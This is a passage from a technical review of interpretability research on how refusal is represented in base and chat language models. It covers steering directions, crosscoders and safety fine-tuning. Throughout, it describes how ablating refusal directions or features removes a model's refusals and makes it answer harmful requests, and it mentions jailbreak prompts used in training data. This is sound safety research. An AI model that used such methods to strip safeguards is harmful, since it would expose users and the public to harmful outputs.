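| Base | Ablation, harmful prompts | 21% | 17% | – |
| SFT | Ablation, harmful prompts | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Instruct | Ablation, harmful prompts | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Base | Addition, harmless prompts | 1% | 59% | – |
| SFT | Addition, harmless prompts | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Instruct | Addition, harmless prompts | 0% | 100% | 8% |

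In Instruct, the base direction failed both tests. The model still refused 95% of harmful requests after the base direction was ablated, compared with 1% after its own direction was ablated. Adding the base direction made it refuse 8% of harmless requests, compared with 100% when its own was added. Du and colleagues also found a very low cosine similarity between the base direction and the directions from both post-trained models. The SFT model's direction transferred much better to Instruct, where ablating it cut refusals of harmful requests to 36% and adding it raised refusals of harmless requests to 98%. So the refusal directions of two models with different post-training were partly interchangeable, but the direction from their common base could not replace either one.

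But the base direction hardly worked in the base model either, where ablating it lowered refusals only from 21% to 17%. Since *b* doesn't control the base model's own refusals, it is a poor test of whether the chat model inherited the mechanism behind them. Its failure in Instruct shows that Instruct doesn't use *b* to refuse, but the base model may still contain something else that Instruct does use.

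The SFT result is odd because adding the base direction made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests, more than the same addition did in the base model, yet ablating that direction had no effect on its refusals of harmful requests. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model is more inclined to refuse and that preference optimisation reduced this tendency in Instruct. That is hard to judge from these models, because Meta didn't build Instruct from the Tülu model, and the two differ in both data and training methods. Ablating the SFT model's own direction also left 79% of its refusals in place, so no single direction found this way accounts for most of that model's refusals.

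Du and colleagues ran the forward test in two of the models that Kissane and colleagues had studied, and reported that it failed there too:

| Chat model | Test | No intervention | Own direction | Base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Ablation, harmful prompts | 85% | 4% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Ablation, harmful prompts | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Addition, harmless prompts | 3% | 68% | 27% |
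| Gemma 2 9B | Addition, harmless prompts | 2% | 75% | 9% |

In Qwen, ablating the base model's direction removed most of the chat model's refusals, nearly as many as ablating the chat model's own direction, so "failed" is too strong for that model. In Gemma, the base direction had little effect on the chat model in either test, although Kissane and colleagues removed the base model's refusals by ablating the chat direction. Compared model by model, the two studies therefore mostly agree. Qwen's directions transfer substantially both ways, while Gemma's transfer only from chat to base. In LLaMA 1, adding the chat direction works in the base model, but ablation doesn't transfer either way.

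### The direction for truth transfers

Du and colleagues found that a different direction from the base model still works in Instruct. They computed it by subtracting average activations on false statements from those on true ones, such as "The city of Paris is in France." When they used it to classify statements as true or false from Instruct's activations, its accuracy was within four percentage points of that of Instruct's own direction on all six test sets. This rules out one explanation for the failures, that post-training changes a model's activations so much that no direction from the base model still works.

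The causal test gave the same result. Adding or subtracting a truth direction can make a model call a true statement false, or a false one true. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible shift in the answer, the base model's truth direction scored 0.66 to 0.90 when used in Instruct, and Instruct's own direction scored 0.62 to 0.88. Post-training can evidently leave a direction intact, so the changes to the refusal direction need a separate explanation.

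The comparison is not quite fair to refusal, though, because the truth measurements were more closely matched across models. All three Llama models could judge statements as true or false after seeing four examples, and the researchers read the truth direction at the same layer and the last token in each model. But the base model refused only about a fifth of harmful requests, and its refusal direction came from a different token position than Instruct's.

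Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, had more control over the training because they fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B themselves. They used three methods and at most about 20,000 prompts. Every method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, so the shift does not require a large commercial training run.

### How much could the method explain?

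A base model has no official chat format, so researchers have to choose one. When Kissane and colleagues used Gemma's chat template with its base model, the model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense, so they had to alter the template. Du and colleagues used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels for the Llama base model and the official template for the Instruct model. Comparing *b* with *c* therefore also compares two prompt formats.

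Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, measured how sensitive base refusals are to small changes in the text. With plain labels, the base version of Olmo-3-7B refused 56% of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest and 5.5% of the safe ones. When they fixed the first few tokens of the reply and let the model continue, refusals of unsafe prompts fell to 18% after "Sure" and rose to about 99% after "I'm sorry". The model refused 38% of unsafe prompts with "Okay" after a single space, but 82% with "Okay" after a full stop and a blank line. The full stop and blank line lowered refusals in two Qwen3 base models, so the effect isn't general. A base model's refusal rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and the difference between 13% in Pythia and 48% elsewhere doesn't mean much by itself.

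Token position could account for part of the low cosine in Llama. Du and colleagues chose the best-performing position for each version, which was the fourth token from the end in the base model and the last token in Instruct. In their plain format, the fourth token from the end is probably the last token of the user's instruction. If activations there mainly encode harm, *b* is close to a harm direction, while *c* is mostly about refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm and refusal directions are nearly at right angles even within a single chat model. Position can't explain the failure in Gemma, where both directions came from the last token at layer 23.

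The studies also differed in how strongly they intervened. Kissane and colleagues tuned how much of a direction to add, while Du and colleagues added each vector at its original length. If *b* is shorter than *c*, adding it changes the activations less, which could help explain the 8% in Instruct. But length can't explain why ablating the base direction also failed in Instruct, because ablation doesn't depend on a vector's length.

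Noise in the base direction is a less likely explanation. Random error in two estimated directions lowers their cosine roughly as follows:

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(ρ*ᵦ* ρ*꜀*)

Here each ρ measures how closely a direction repeats when it is estimated from other prompts of the same kind, and 1 means it repeats perfectly. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a repeatability of 0.99 for both directions in OLMo-3, so noise barely affects the cosine of 0.155 between them. Nguyen and colleagues also found that directions from resampled prompts mostly had cosines above 0.9 with the originals. But high repeatability doesn't mean that *b* is about refusal, because a direction that mostly represents topic would repeat just as well.

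Matching stock phrases can overcount or undercount refusals. The list that Du and colleagues used includes "I don't" and "I am not", so a base model that begins with "I don't know" counts as refusing. Incompetent refusals also count the same as moral objections. But a base model may decline in words that aren't on the list. Nguyen and colleagues suspected this after phrase matching found refusals in 0.4% of the Gemma base model's replies to harmless XSTest prompts, while a safety classifier found them in 3.2%. This is weak evidence, because the same classifier found no refusals from a fine-tuned Gemma model for which phrase matching gave a 36% refusal rate.

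A low refusal score doesn't mean that a base model complied. When Olmo did not refuse an unsafe prompt, Wang and colleagues' classifier labelled only 62% of its replies as harmful. The rest could include rambling or a change of subject. An ablation that makes a base model less coherent could therefore look like one that removes its refusals. Kissane and colleagues checked replies by hand, so this is less of a concern for their Qwen and Gemma results.

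### A toy example with three axes

An invented example shows how the chat direction can be readable in a base model, and work there when added, even though the base direction fails in the chat model. Suppose that activations have three axes at right angles to one another, for harm recognition, refusal execution and topic:

| | Harm recognition | Refusal execution | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat direction *c* | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0 |
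| Base direction *b* | 0.5 | 0 | 0.87 |

Both vectors have a length of about 1. Their cosine is therefore about

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0 + 0 × 0.87 = 0.15

and only about 2% of the squared length of either lies along the other. In this imagined base model, harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in harm and topic but not in refusal execution.

The reading test still succeeds. The two sets' averages differ by 0.15 along the chat direction, entirely because of harm recognition. If activations within each set are normally distributed along that direction with a standard deviation of 0.05, the averages are three standard deviations apart, and a cut-off halfway between them would sort about 93% of prompts correctly. Arditi and colleagues' observation is therefore compatible with a base direction almost at right angles to the chat direction.

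Forward ablation fails because removing *b̂* from *c* leaves about (0.23, 0.95, −0.13), which has slightly less harm recognition but all of the refusal execution. The chat model would still refuse, as Instruct did in 95% of cases.

Adding *b* to a harmless request may or may not cause a refusal. It supplies harm and topic but no refusal execution, so the model refuses only if its later layers turn the harm signal into a refusal. A model that does this readily would refuse when *b* is added and would still refuse harmful requests when *b̂* is ablated, which is the odd combination in the SFT model. For this to explain the difference between the models, Instruct would have to respond less to the harm signal in *b*. The example doesn't explain why it would, and Zhao and colleagues found that adding a harm direction makes chat models refuse harmless requests. Perhaps *b* has to be added to Instruct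 at greater strength, or perhaps the real base direction contains less harm and more topic than the one in the example.

Backward addition succeeds if the base model's later layers respond to the execution axis. Adding *c* adds a component of 0.95 along this axis. The base model's prompts do not normally differ along it, and Makelov and colleagues would call it a dormant direction.

A small change to the example reproduces Gemma's asymmetry. If the base model produces a little refusal execution of its own, so that *b* = (0.5, 0.2, 0.84), the cosine between *b* and *c* rises to 0.34. Although the cosine is symmetric, the effects of ablation differ. Removing *ĉ* from *b* changes the execution part from 0.2 to about −0.13, which eliminates the base model's refusal signal. Removing *b̂* from *c* lowers the execution part only from 0.95 to 0.88. This is because the chat direction consists mostly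 of refusal execution, so ablating it can remove a weak refusal signal, while the base direction consists mostly of other components, so ablating it barely reduces a strong one.

### What successful backward steering shows

Adding *c* to a base model changes its activations at one layer but none of its weights, so all the later computation, including the final step from activations to words, still uses the pretrained weights. If the result is a coherent refusal, the base model could already turn *c* into refusal words, and post-training did not have to build that ability. Post-training may only have had to produce *c* on many more harmful requests, in which case it repurposed an existing component rather than creating a new one.

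It is less certain how much ability this requires. The chat direction might mainly make the model likely to open with an apology, which any model trained on human text could roughly continue into a refusal. When Wang and colleagues fixed the opening of the Olmo base model's responses as "I'm sorry", it went on to refuse, even for most harmless requests. A test on the chat version of Llama 3 8B gives some reason to think the direction affects more than word choice. After Arditi and colleagues removed the direction, the model would still write a standard refusal sentence when asked, so the removal had not simply blocked those words.

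Backward ablation doesn't have this weakness, because the base model has to produce the refusal itself. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating the chat direction stopped these refusals, so the base models both produced the signal and relied on it. In LLaMA 1, the base model responded to an added direction but kept refusing when a direction was ablated, so its own refusals probably depended on something else. The chat model there may have gained a new component, or it may have learned to activate an old one that the base model seldom used. Either would lower the cosine between *b* and *c*, so comparing the two whole directions can't distinguish between these possibilities.

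## Old features with new triggers: comparing base and chat models feature by feature

Researchers can compare the base and chat models feature by feature to tell whether a component of the refusal direction is new or is an old one that the chat model uses more often. If the features in the chat model's refusal direction also exist in a dictionary learned from the base model, they probably predate post-training. Researchers can then check whether the same prompts activate them in both models.

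One method is to train an SAE on the base model and apply it unchanged to the chat model. Another is to train a crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary from both models at once. In the ideal case, each origin would leave its own pattern:

| Origin | Base-trained SAE applied to the chat model | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The same features are active on the same prompts | A feature has nearly the same vector in both models |
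| Repurposed | The same features are active on different prompts or at different strengths | Two features share a vector but are active in different contexts |
| Rotated | Other base features stand in for the original one | A feature's vectors in the two models point in different directions |
| New | Part of the activation stays unexplained | A feature has a vector in the chat model only |

Real results are harder to sort. A dictionary has far more vectors than the space has dimensions, so a combination of old vectors can approximate a direction that the base model never used.

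### A base dictionary in six chat models

Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on general text at three depths in six base models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and then applied them to the matching chat models. Switching the base model's input from general text to conversations raised the share of variance the SAEs left unexplained by about 5%, and switching from the base to the chat model raised it by another 2% to 3%. Neither switch made much difference in Qwen2.5, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in its pretraining data.

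Base dictionaries might transfer well simply because the two models' activations are so similar. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran both models on the same text and kept only the tokens where their activations had a cosine below 0.9, which were 13% to 17% of the total. For these tokens they computed two ratios:

explained ratio = |*x*꜀ − *x̂*꜀|² / |*x*꜀ − *x*ᵦ|²

intersection ratio = (features active in both models) / (features active in either)

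Here *x*꜀ and *x*ᵦ are the chat and base activations, and *x̂*꜀ is the SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation. The explained ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the base features described the chat activation better than the base model's own activation did. The intersection ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each SAE uses 100 features per token, so between 18 and 67 of the 100 were the same in both models. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features are active rather than creating new ones.

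The explained ratio is a lenient test, because the SAE takes the chat activation as input and only has to compress it. If two activations have equal length and a cosine of 0.9, the squared distance between them is 20% of either one's squared length. Ratios of 0.3 to 0.7 then leave 6% to 14% of the chat activation's squared length unexplained, which could include a new feature that matters a lot for a few prompts.

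The intersection ratio needs a control, such as the overlap after a random change of the same size, because the list of active features can change a lot when activations barely change. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared a small Gemma 3 model before and after further training on a test of logical inference. In a late layer, the two models' activations had a cosine similarity of 0.960, but their lists of feature strengths had a cosine similarity of only 0.557. Feature drift would lower the intersection ratio, but the sensitivity of SAEs to small changes could also lower it.

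### Rebuilding refusal from the base dictionary

Galichin and colleagues looked at refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They used the base-trained SAE throughout, but chose features from it in two ways. One set contained the 64 features that distinguished harmful from harmless prompts most strongly in the chat model, and the other contained the 64 that did so in the base model. They fitted each set to the chat model's refusal direction *r* and tested both rebuilt vectors in the chat model:

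| | Features chosen from chat activations | Features chosen from base activations |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with *r* | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Share of *r*'s squared length | 26% | 12% |
| Safety score after ablation | About 0.1 | About 0.7 |
| Refusals of harmless prompts after addition | About 50% | Under 5% |

The safety score is the share of replies to 100 harmful prompts that a classifier judged safe. It was 1.0 without intervention. Ablating the vector rebuilt from features chosen with the chat model lowered the score about as much as ablating *r* itself. Only 5 of the 64 features appeared in both sets. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning produced refusal by making existing features respond to harmful instructions.

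The causal result is strong evidence that vectors from the base model's dictionary can be combined into a direction that controls refusal in the chat model. It is weaker evidence about where *r* came from, because the 64 features leave 74% of its squared length unexplained. That remainder could be new, could consist of old features outside the chosen 64, or could be missing from the dictionary because the SAE was trained on general text, which often produces poor features for refusal. The 26% that the features do explain is still far above chance, since 64 random vectors in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would capture about 3%. Even the features chosen from base activations capture much more than 3%.

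The unexplained part of *r* may still matter, even though the ablation succeeded. The rebuilt vector has a cosine of 0.51 with *r*, so 74% of its squared length lies at right angles to *r*. Ablating it removes only about a quarter of *r*'s squared length, along with a good deal that isn't in *r*, and some of the effect may come from removing the rest. Wollschläger and colleagues did find a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means. Fine-tuning may also have combined old features into a new direction, in which case "repurposed" would describe the features but not the direction.

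The comparison between the two sets of features was also uneven because their rebuilt vectors differed in length. A least-squares fit produces a vector whose length is its cosine with *r* times the length of *r*, so these were about 0.51 and 0.34 times as long as *r*. Unless the researchers rescaled them, adding them moved activations along *r* by only 26% and 12% as far as adding *r* itself would. This may partly explain why the base-chosen features failed the addition test, but not why they did poorly under ablation, which doesn't depend on vector length.

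The choice of features also didn't isolate the difference between the models. Galichin and colleagues read the chat model's activations at the end of the chat template, but the base model's at a line break straight after the instruction. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at these two positions group prompts differently even within one chat model, so changing the position alone could replace many of the 64 features, without any fine-tuning.

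The argument for repurposing also assumes that base models don't refuse, but several often do when the prompt is formatted as a dialogue. A base model is unlikely to refuse a bare instruction followed by a line break, so features that accompany its refusals could have been inactive for that reason alone. If they become active when the base model does refuse, they are inherited, not repurposed. To test this, researchers would need to measure the same 64 features in both models, using the same dialogue format and prompts that the base model refuses. The study makes a wholly new refusal mechanism less likely in this model, but it doesn't show which of the old features changed their triggers.

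### Crosscoders and the label "chat-only"

A crosscoder avoids having to choose which model the dictionary comes from. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method for comparing models in 2024. Both models read the same text, and for each token the crosscoder computes one list of feature strengths from the two activations together. It then rebuilds each activation from that list, but with a separate set of vectors for each model:

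*x*ᵦ ≈ *f*₁*u*₁ + *f*₂*u*₂ + *f*₃*u*₃ + …

*x*꜀ ≈ *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + *f*₃*v*₃ + …

(with a fixed offset added to each). A feature that only the chat model uses should end up with a base vector *u* of length zero, since it would only get in the way of rebuilding the base activation. Researchers therefore sort features by the score

Δ = ½ (1 + (|*v*| − |*u*|) / max(|*u*|, |*v*|))

which is 0 if the feature has no chat vector, 0.5 if its two vectors are equally long and 1 if it has no base vector. By convention, "chat-only" means a score of at least 0.9 and "shared" means 0.4 to 0.6. Some arithmetic shows what this allows. A chat-only feature can still have a base vector up to 20% as long as its chat vector, while the shorter vector of a shared feature must be at least 80% as long as the other.

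Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the original training objective puts many features in the wrong group. That objective penalizes each feature by *f*(|*u*| + |*v*|), which keeps the number of active features small but has two side effects.

One is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty removes a base vector that should be there. Suppose that a concept contributes an amount *s* to the base activation and the crosscoder assigns it an amount *t* = *f*|*u*|. In a simplified version of the objective, training minimises

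½(*s* − *t*)² + λ*t*

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best value is *t* = *s* − λ, or zero if *s* is smaller than λ. A concept that is weak in the base model and strong in the chat model can therefore lose its base vector entirely and appear to be chat-only. This is exactly what would happen to an old feature that fine-tuning had strengthened.

The other side effect is latent decoupling, where the crosscoder can learn two model-specific features for one concept that both models have. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same way, with vectors of length 1 and a strength of 3. A single shared feature has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are always active together have a total penalty of 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6 and rebuild the activations equally well, so training doesn't favor the shared feature.

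Minder and colleagues detect both failures with a method they call latent scaling. For each supposedly chat-only feature, they find the multiple of its chat vector that best fits the base model's activations and divide it by the multiple that best fits the chat model's. The ratio is near 0 if the base model hardly has the feature and near 1 if the feature is equally strong in both models. They compute the ratio separately for the part of the base activation that the crosscoder reconstructs, where a decoupled feature would appear, and for the part it misses, where a shrunken feature would appear.

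They also replaced the penalty. Their BatchTopK crosscoder keeps only the strongest features across a batch of tokens, with no direct charge for the length of a vector. A decoupled pair now takes up two of the limited places when one shared feature would do. In the table, a "false" feature is one whose ratio is above 0.6:

| Models compared | Chat-only features, original penalty | Of which false | Chat-only features, BatchTopK | Of which false |
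|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1 feature |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13 features |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 2 features |

In Gemma, the corrected count is 134 out of 73,728 features, or about 0.2%. Chat training may have added more than that, because BatchTopK favours shared features. A feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model beats one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. The count also depends on the cut-off. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest scores, 301 have both ratios below 0.2 and 2,035 have both below 0.6.

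Chat-specific features have a large effect on behaviour, although there are few of them. Minder and colleagues added groups of features to the base model's activations at the middle layer of Gemma and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. They then measured how far the predictions differed from the chat model's. Adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 BatchTopK features removed 50% of the difference early in the reply, compared with 6% for the other half. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens. Using the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else worked as well as adding the chat-specific half. Refusal also seems to form at these tokens, but the base model had little or no training on the template, so some chat-only features may simply reflect the chat model's training on the format.

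The crosscoder's features don't capture all of the behavioural difference between the base and chat models later in the reply. Over full replies, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of that difference as all the features together. The dictionary may therefore be missing some of what post-training adds.

### The refusal features that survive the correction

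Several of Gemma's 134 chat-only features concern refusal. One was active on a question about building a bomb but stayed at zero for insults and an awkward question about sex. Another did nearly the reverse, staying at zero on the bomb question but responding strongly to a remark about disliking French people. A third, broader feature responded to all of these, and a fourth became active after the model had refused, whether the user had requested something offensive or asked where Paris is.

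Minder and colleagues tested two of these features by strengthening them while the model read a request for help making cheese. When they strengthened the feature for harmful instructions, the model said it couldn't give instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. When they strengthened the feature for stereotypes, it warned that stereotypes about the topic were harmful. In both cases it then discussed how cheese is made. The features evidently lead the model to give different reasons for refusing, much as the directions for different kinds of refusal did in Joad and colleagues' experiments.

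The chat-only set also includes features for false claims by the user, missing information, questions about the model's own feelings, and facts the model can't look up. These resemble the non-safety refusals that share part of the refusal direction. So chat training affected features for declining and correcting in general, and "chat-only" doesn't mean "safety-specific".

A "chat-only" feature may have existed before chat training. Minder and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an old one that chat training made active in different contexts. A crosscoder compares the two models on the same tokens. If a harmful request activates a feature in the chat model but not in the base model, the feature doesn't help reconstruct the base model's activation there, even if the base model uses the same vector elsewhere.

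In the crosscoder with the original penalty, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature whose vectors had a cosine above 0.9. In 60% of the pairs, the two features were active mostly in different contexts, and in a few pairs they were almost never active together. Decoupling alone doesn't explain this, because it would make both features active in the same contexts. This is the clearest evidence in either study of old vectors with new triggers, but the pairs include only a few per cent of the chat-only and base-only features, and Minder and colleagues don't say whether any of them concern refusal.

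The BatchTopK results give less support to repurposing. None of the chat-only features in that crosscoder, including the refusal features, had a vector with a cosine above 0.9 to that of any shared or base-only feature, so the refusal features are not close copies of single base-model features. They could still be combinations of several, as in the rebuilt direction of Galichin and colleagues, or rotated versions of old ones. Rotation appears to be common, since only 61% of the shared features in this crosscoder had base and chat vectors with a cosine above 0.9. The figure was 90% in the crosscoder with the original penalty, so the apparent amount of rotation depends on how the dictionary was trained.

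The surviving refusal features may not be wholly absent from the base model. For the four that respond to harmful or sensitive requests, the scaling ratio on the rebuilt part of the base activation was between 0.15 and 0.25, so the base model's activations seem to contain something along these vectors at about a fifth of the chat model's strength. This could be a weak early version of each feature or an overlap with unrelated ones.

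*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models from different companies and describes a more specialised refusal feature. The feature, found in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B but not in the other model, is for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Suppressing it stopped these refusals, and strengthening it made the model treat harmless questions as requests for copyrighted material. When the refusals stopped, the model mostly invented text instead of reciting the original, so the feature controls whether the model declines, not whether it knows the material. A rule about copyright seems more likely to come from a developer's policy than from ordinary text. But the two models differ in pretraining as well as post-training, so the comparison can't show which stage of training produced the feature.

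### Refusal features in models with further fine-tuning

Ordinary crosscoders are poor at finding the effects of narrow fine-tuning, such as training on a single kind of bad advice, because small changes contribute little to the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the objective to give such changes more weight. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that can differ between the models and require these features to predict the difference between the two activations:

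|(*x*ₐ − *x*₀) − (difference predicted by the non-shared features)|²

where *x*₀ is an activation before fine-tuning and *x*ₐ one after. They also include replies written by each model, so that the texts themselves contain traces of the new behaviour.

The method found features that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten test cases. In versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports, it found two features. Adjusting one raised or lowered the rate of harmful advice, including on subjects outside the training data. Strengthening the other made the models refuse even harmless questions, and weakening it made them answer harmful ones. This refusal feature was most active on harmful requests followed by refusals containing words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "ethical".

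This narrow fine-tuning didn't target refusal, so the result suggests that teaching a model to give bad advice also alters its refusal mechanism. The mechanism existed before this fine-tuning, since adding the same refusal vector to the earlier models also made them refuse. A feature can therefore stand out in a comparison of two models because fine-tuning changed how strongly it acts, even if the earlier model could already use it.

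This case clearly shows an old feature being adjusted, but it doesn't show that the feature dates from pretraining, because the Llama model that Kassem and colleagues call the base was Meta's Instruct model, which had already learned to refuse. Their check for false discoveries was also easy to pass. No feature stood out when they compared two identical copies of a model, but identical copies have no differences to find. Comparing two models after different but harmless fine-tuning would have been a harder test.

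Chopra's study has the same limitation. It started with the chat version of Gemma 3 1B and fine-tuned four separate copies, one each on logical inference, school mathematics, refusals of harmful requests and tool use. The tool-use copy was trained on 50 examples and the others on 2,000 each. Safety training switched 30 features on or off at layer 7 but only 10 at layer 22, so Chopra concludes that it mainly affects early layers, unlike the other kinds of training.

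Those totals don't support the conclusion. The analysis first looked for directions of change that disturbed unusually many features, then listed the ten most affected features for each. Safety training had three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, so the totals were 30 and 10 regardless of how many features changed overall. The direct measure of change suggests that the late layer changed more, as it did for the other tasks. After safety training, the feature strengths had a cosine similarity of 0.898 with the originals at layer 7 but 0.707 at layer 22.

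The types of feature are more informative, though the sample is small. Of the 30 listed for layer 7, only two had descriptions related to safety, and none of the 10 at layer 22 did. Most concerned reasoning, formatting, conversational style or unrelated subjects. If a model already refuses, training on more refusals may require little change to its safety features. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that safety data mainly changes safety features.

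### What this means for the superficial alignment hypothesis

Feature drift is a detailed version of an older idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model's knowledge and abilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that alignment, meaning training as an assistant, teaches the model which of the styles and formats it already knows to use with people. For refusal, this would mean that the base model can already recognise a harmful request and decline it, and that post-training makes declining the usual response.

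In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis into three kinds. Fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples can produce a good assistant, training a set of parameters less than 1% the size of the model can be enough, and a careful prompt can make a base model follow instructions with no training at all. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more post-training than these small amounts. The two sides can end up arguing about different claims because the hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". For example, it is unclear whether refusing to explain how to make a bomb is a format or an ability.

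Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a definition in terms of program length. The complexity of a task *T* at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, is

*C*(*T*_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ on *T*

The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would need a very long program without the pretrained model need only a short one with it. They found that programs as small as 151 kilobytes could perform strongly on some tasks in mathematics, translation and instruction following. Reaching the best performance with only the pretrained model could require a program of megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training shortened it by several orders of magnitude.

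They didn't study refusal, but the earlier steering results can be measured the same way. A refusal direction for Gemma 2 9B is a list of 3,584 numbers, or about 7 kilobytes at two bytes each. Kissane and colleagues found that adding such a direction is enough to make a base model refuse most harmful requests, so by this measure refusal takes very little information. Making the model refuse selectively may take more, since the same addition can also make it refuse harmless requests.

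A different kind of support comes from tasks where a model represents the right answer but doesn't give it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether six base models and their post-trained versions could judge if statements containing a negation were true. A simple classifier could read the truth from every model's activations almost perfectly, but several base models answered poorly, and post-training corrected their answers. By the middle layers, the correction was in the activations at the tokens after the statement, not at the statement's own tokens. This resembles the account in which a model recognises harm while reading the request and forms a refusal at the template tokens that follow. Post-training would then have to connect an existing representation to the reply.

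Laubrock's results also show that such a change can affect how well a model performs a task. Post-training made models less accurate on average at judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text, although their activations still separated the two kinds of text. In the two model families with snapshots from each stage of post-training, Laubrock swapped layers between snapshots and traced this change to the early layers. Laubrock considers the results largely consistent with the hypothesis in terms of how the text is represented, but not with the view that post-training affects only the last steps before the answer.

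The feature comparisons also partly support the hypothesis. About 85% of the features in Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder are shared, and vectors from a base dictionary are enough to control refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Both results fit the view that post-training mostly reuses what pretraining provides. But the chat-only refusal features distinguish between kinds of harmful request and supply different reasons for declining, which is hard to describe as a choice of format. Galichin and colleagues themselves regard refusal as more complex than that. Program length can't resolve the question either, because 7 kilobytes could switch on a mechanism the base model already had or supply a small part it lacked.

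## What safety fine-tuning writes into the model

Comparing a base model with its chat version can't isolate the effect of safety training. Researchers can get closer by doing the safety training themselves and recording the model's activations before and after. They can also calculate how a single step of refusal training moves an activation. With both methods, the change appears to be concentrated in a few directions, but the model may already have had those directions before safety training.

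### The safety residual space

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied the directions along which safety fine-tuning shifts a model's activations, which they call the safety residual space. They ran the same prompts through a model before and after safety training and recorded the activations at the position where the reply begins. For each layer, they then fitted

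*x′* ≈ *Ax* + *t*

where *x* is the activation before training and *x′* the activation after it. The matrix *A* and the fixed shift *t* are the ones that minimise the average squared error. If training changed nothing, *A* would be the identity matrix *I*, which leaves every vector as it is, and *t* would be zero. *A* − *I* therefore describes the part of the change that varies with the prompt. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into simple pieces, from the largest to the smallest, so that apart from *t* the change in an activation is

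σ₁(*v*₁ · *x*)*u*₁ + σ₂(*v*₂ · *x*)*u*₂ + σ₃(*v*₃ · *x*)*u*₃ + …

Each piece measures how far the old activation extends along *v*, multiplies that by a strength σ, and adds the result along *u*. The *v* vectors are at right angles to one another, and so are the *u* vectors. Pan and colleagues use the *v* vectors as their components and call *v*₁ the dominant one.

These components show what the change depends on, which may differ from what it adds. Suppose activations have one axis for harm recognition and one for refusal execution, and training adds two units of refusal for every unit of harm. *A* − *I* then has a single term, with *v* along the harm axis, *u* along the refusal axis and σ = 2. The dominant component would be the harm direction, even though training changed activations only along the refusal axis.

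### A dominant component and several smaller ones

Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat model, on 1,300 harmful prompts, including several kinds of jailbreak, and 1,300 harmless ones. They trained one version by supervised fine-tuning and another by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one of two replies. Training lowered the average harmfulness score of replies to jailbreaks from 0.65 to 0.05.

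Pan and colleagues measured the effective rank of the change at each layer, which is the number of components needed to account for a chosen share of the summed σ². In the supervised version, the effective rank was one in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and fell back to one at the last layer. In the DPO version, it kept rising to the last layer. They suggest that DPO's pairs of replies lead to more varied outputs. The supervised version also learned to output one of two labels, safe or unsafe, which requires only one direction at the output, while DPO used written replies.

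Pan and colleagues take the low rank in early layers to mean that training neither added nor strengthened directions there. But effective rank measures how concentrated a change is, not how large, so even a large change would have an effective rank of one if it were along a single direction.

In later layers, the dominant component predicted whether the model would refuse about as well as the usual refusal direction did. Removing the dominant component of layer 25 eliminated the fine-tuned model's ability to refuse. To interpret the components, Pan and colleagues traced their activity back to individual tokens in a handwritten jailbreak prompt. They also estimated how much each component at layer 14 contributes to the dominant component at layer 25:

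| Component at layer 14 | Tokens with the most influence on it | Contribution to the dominant component at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (dominant) | "divisive", "ideologies" | 0.517 |
| 2 | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | −0.108 |
| 5 | The parts of "ChatGPT" | 0.094 |
| 6 | "happy", "help", "Imagine" | 0.086 |

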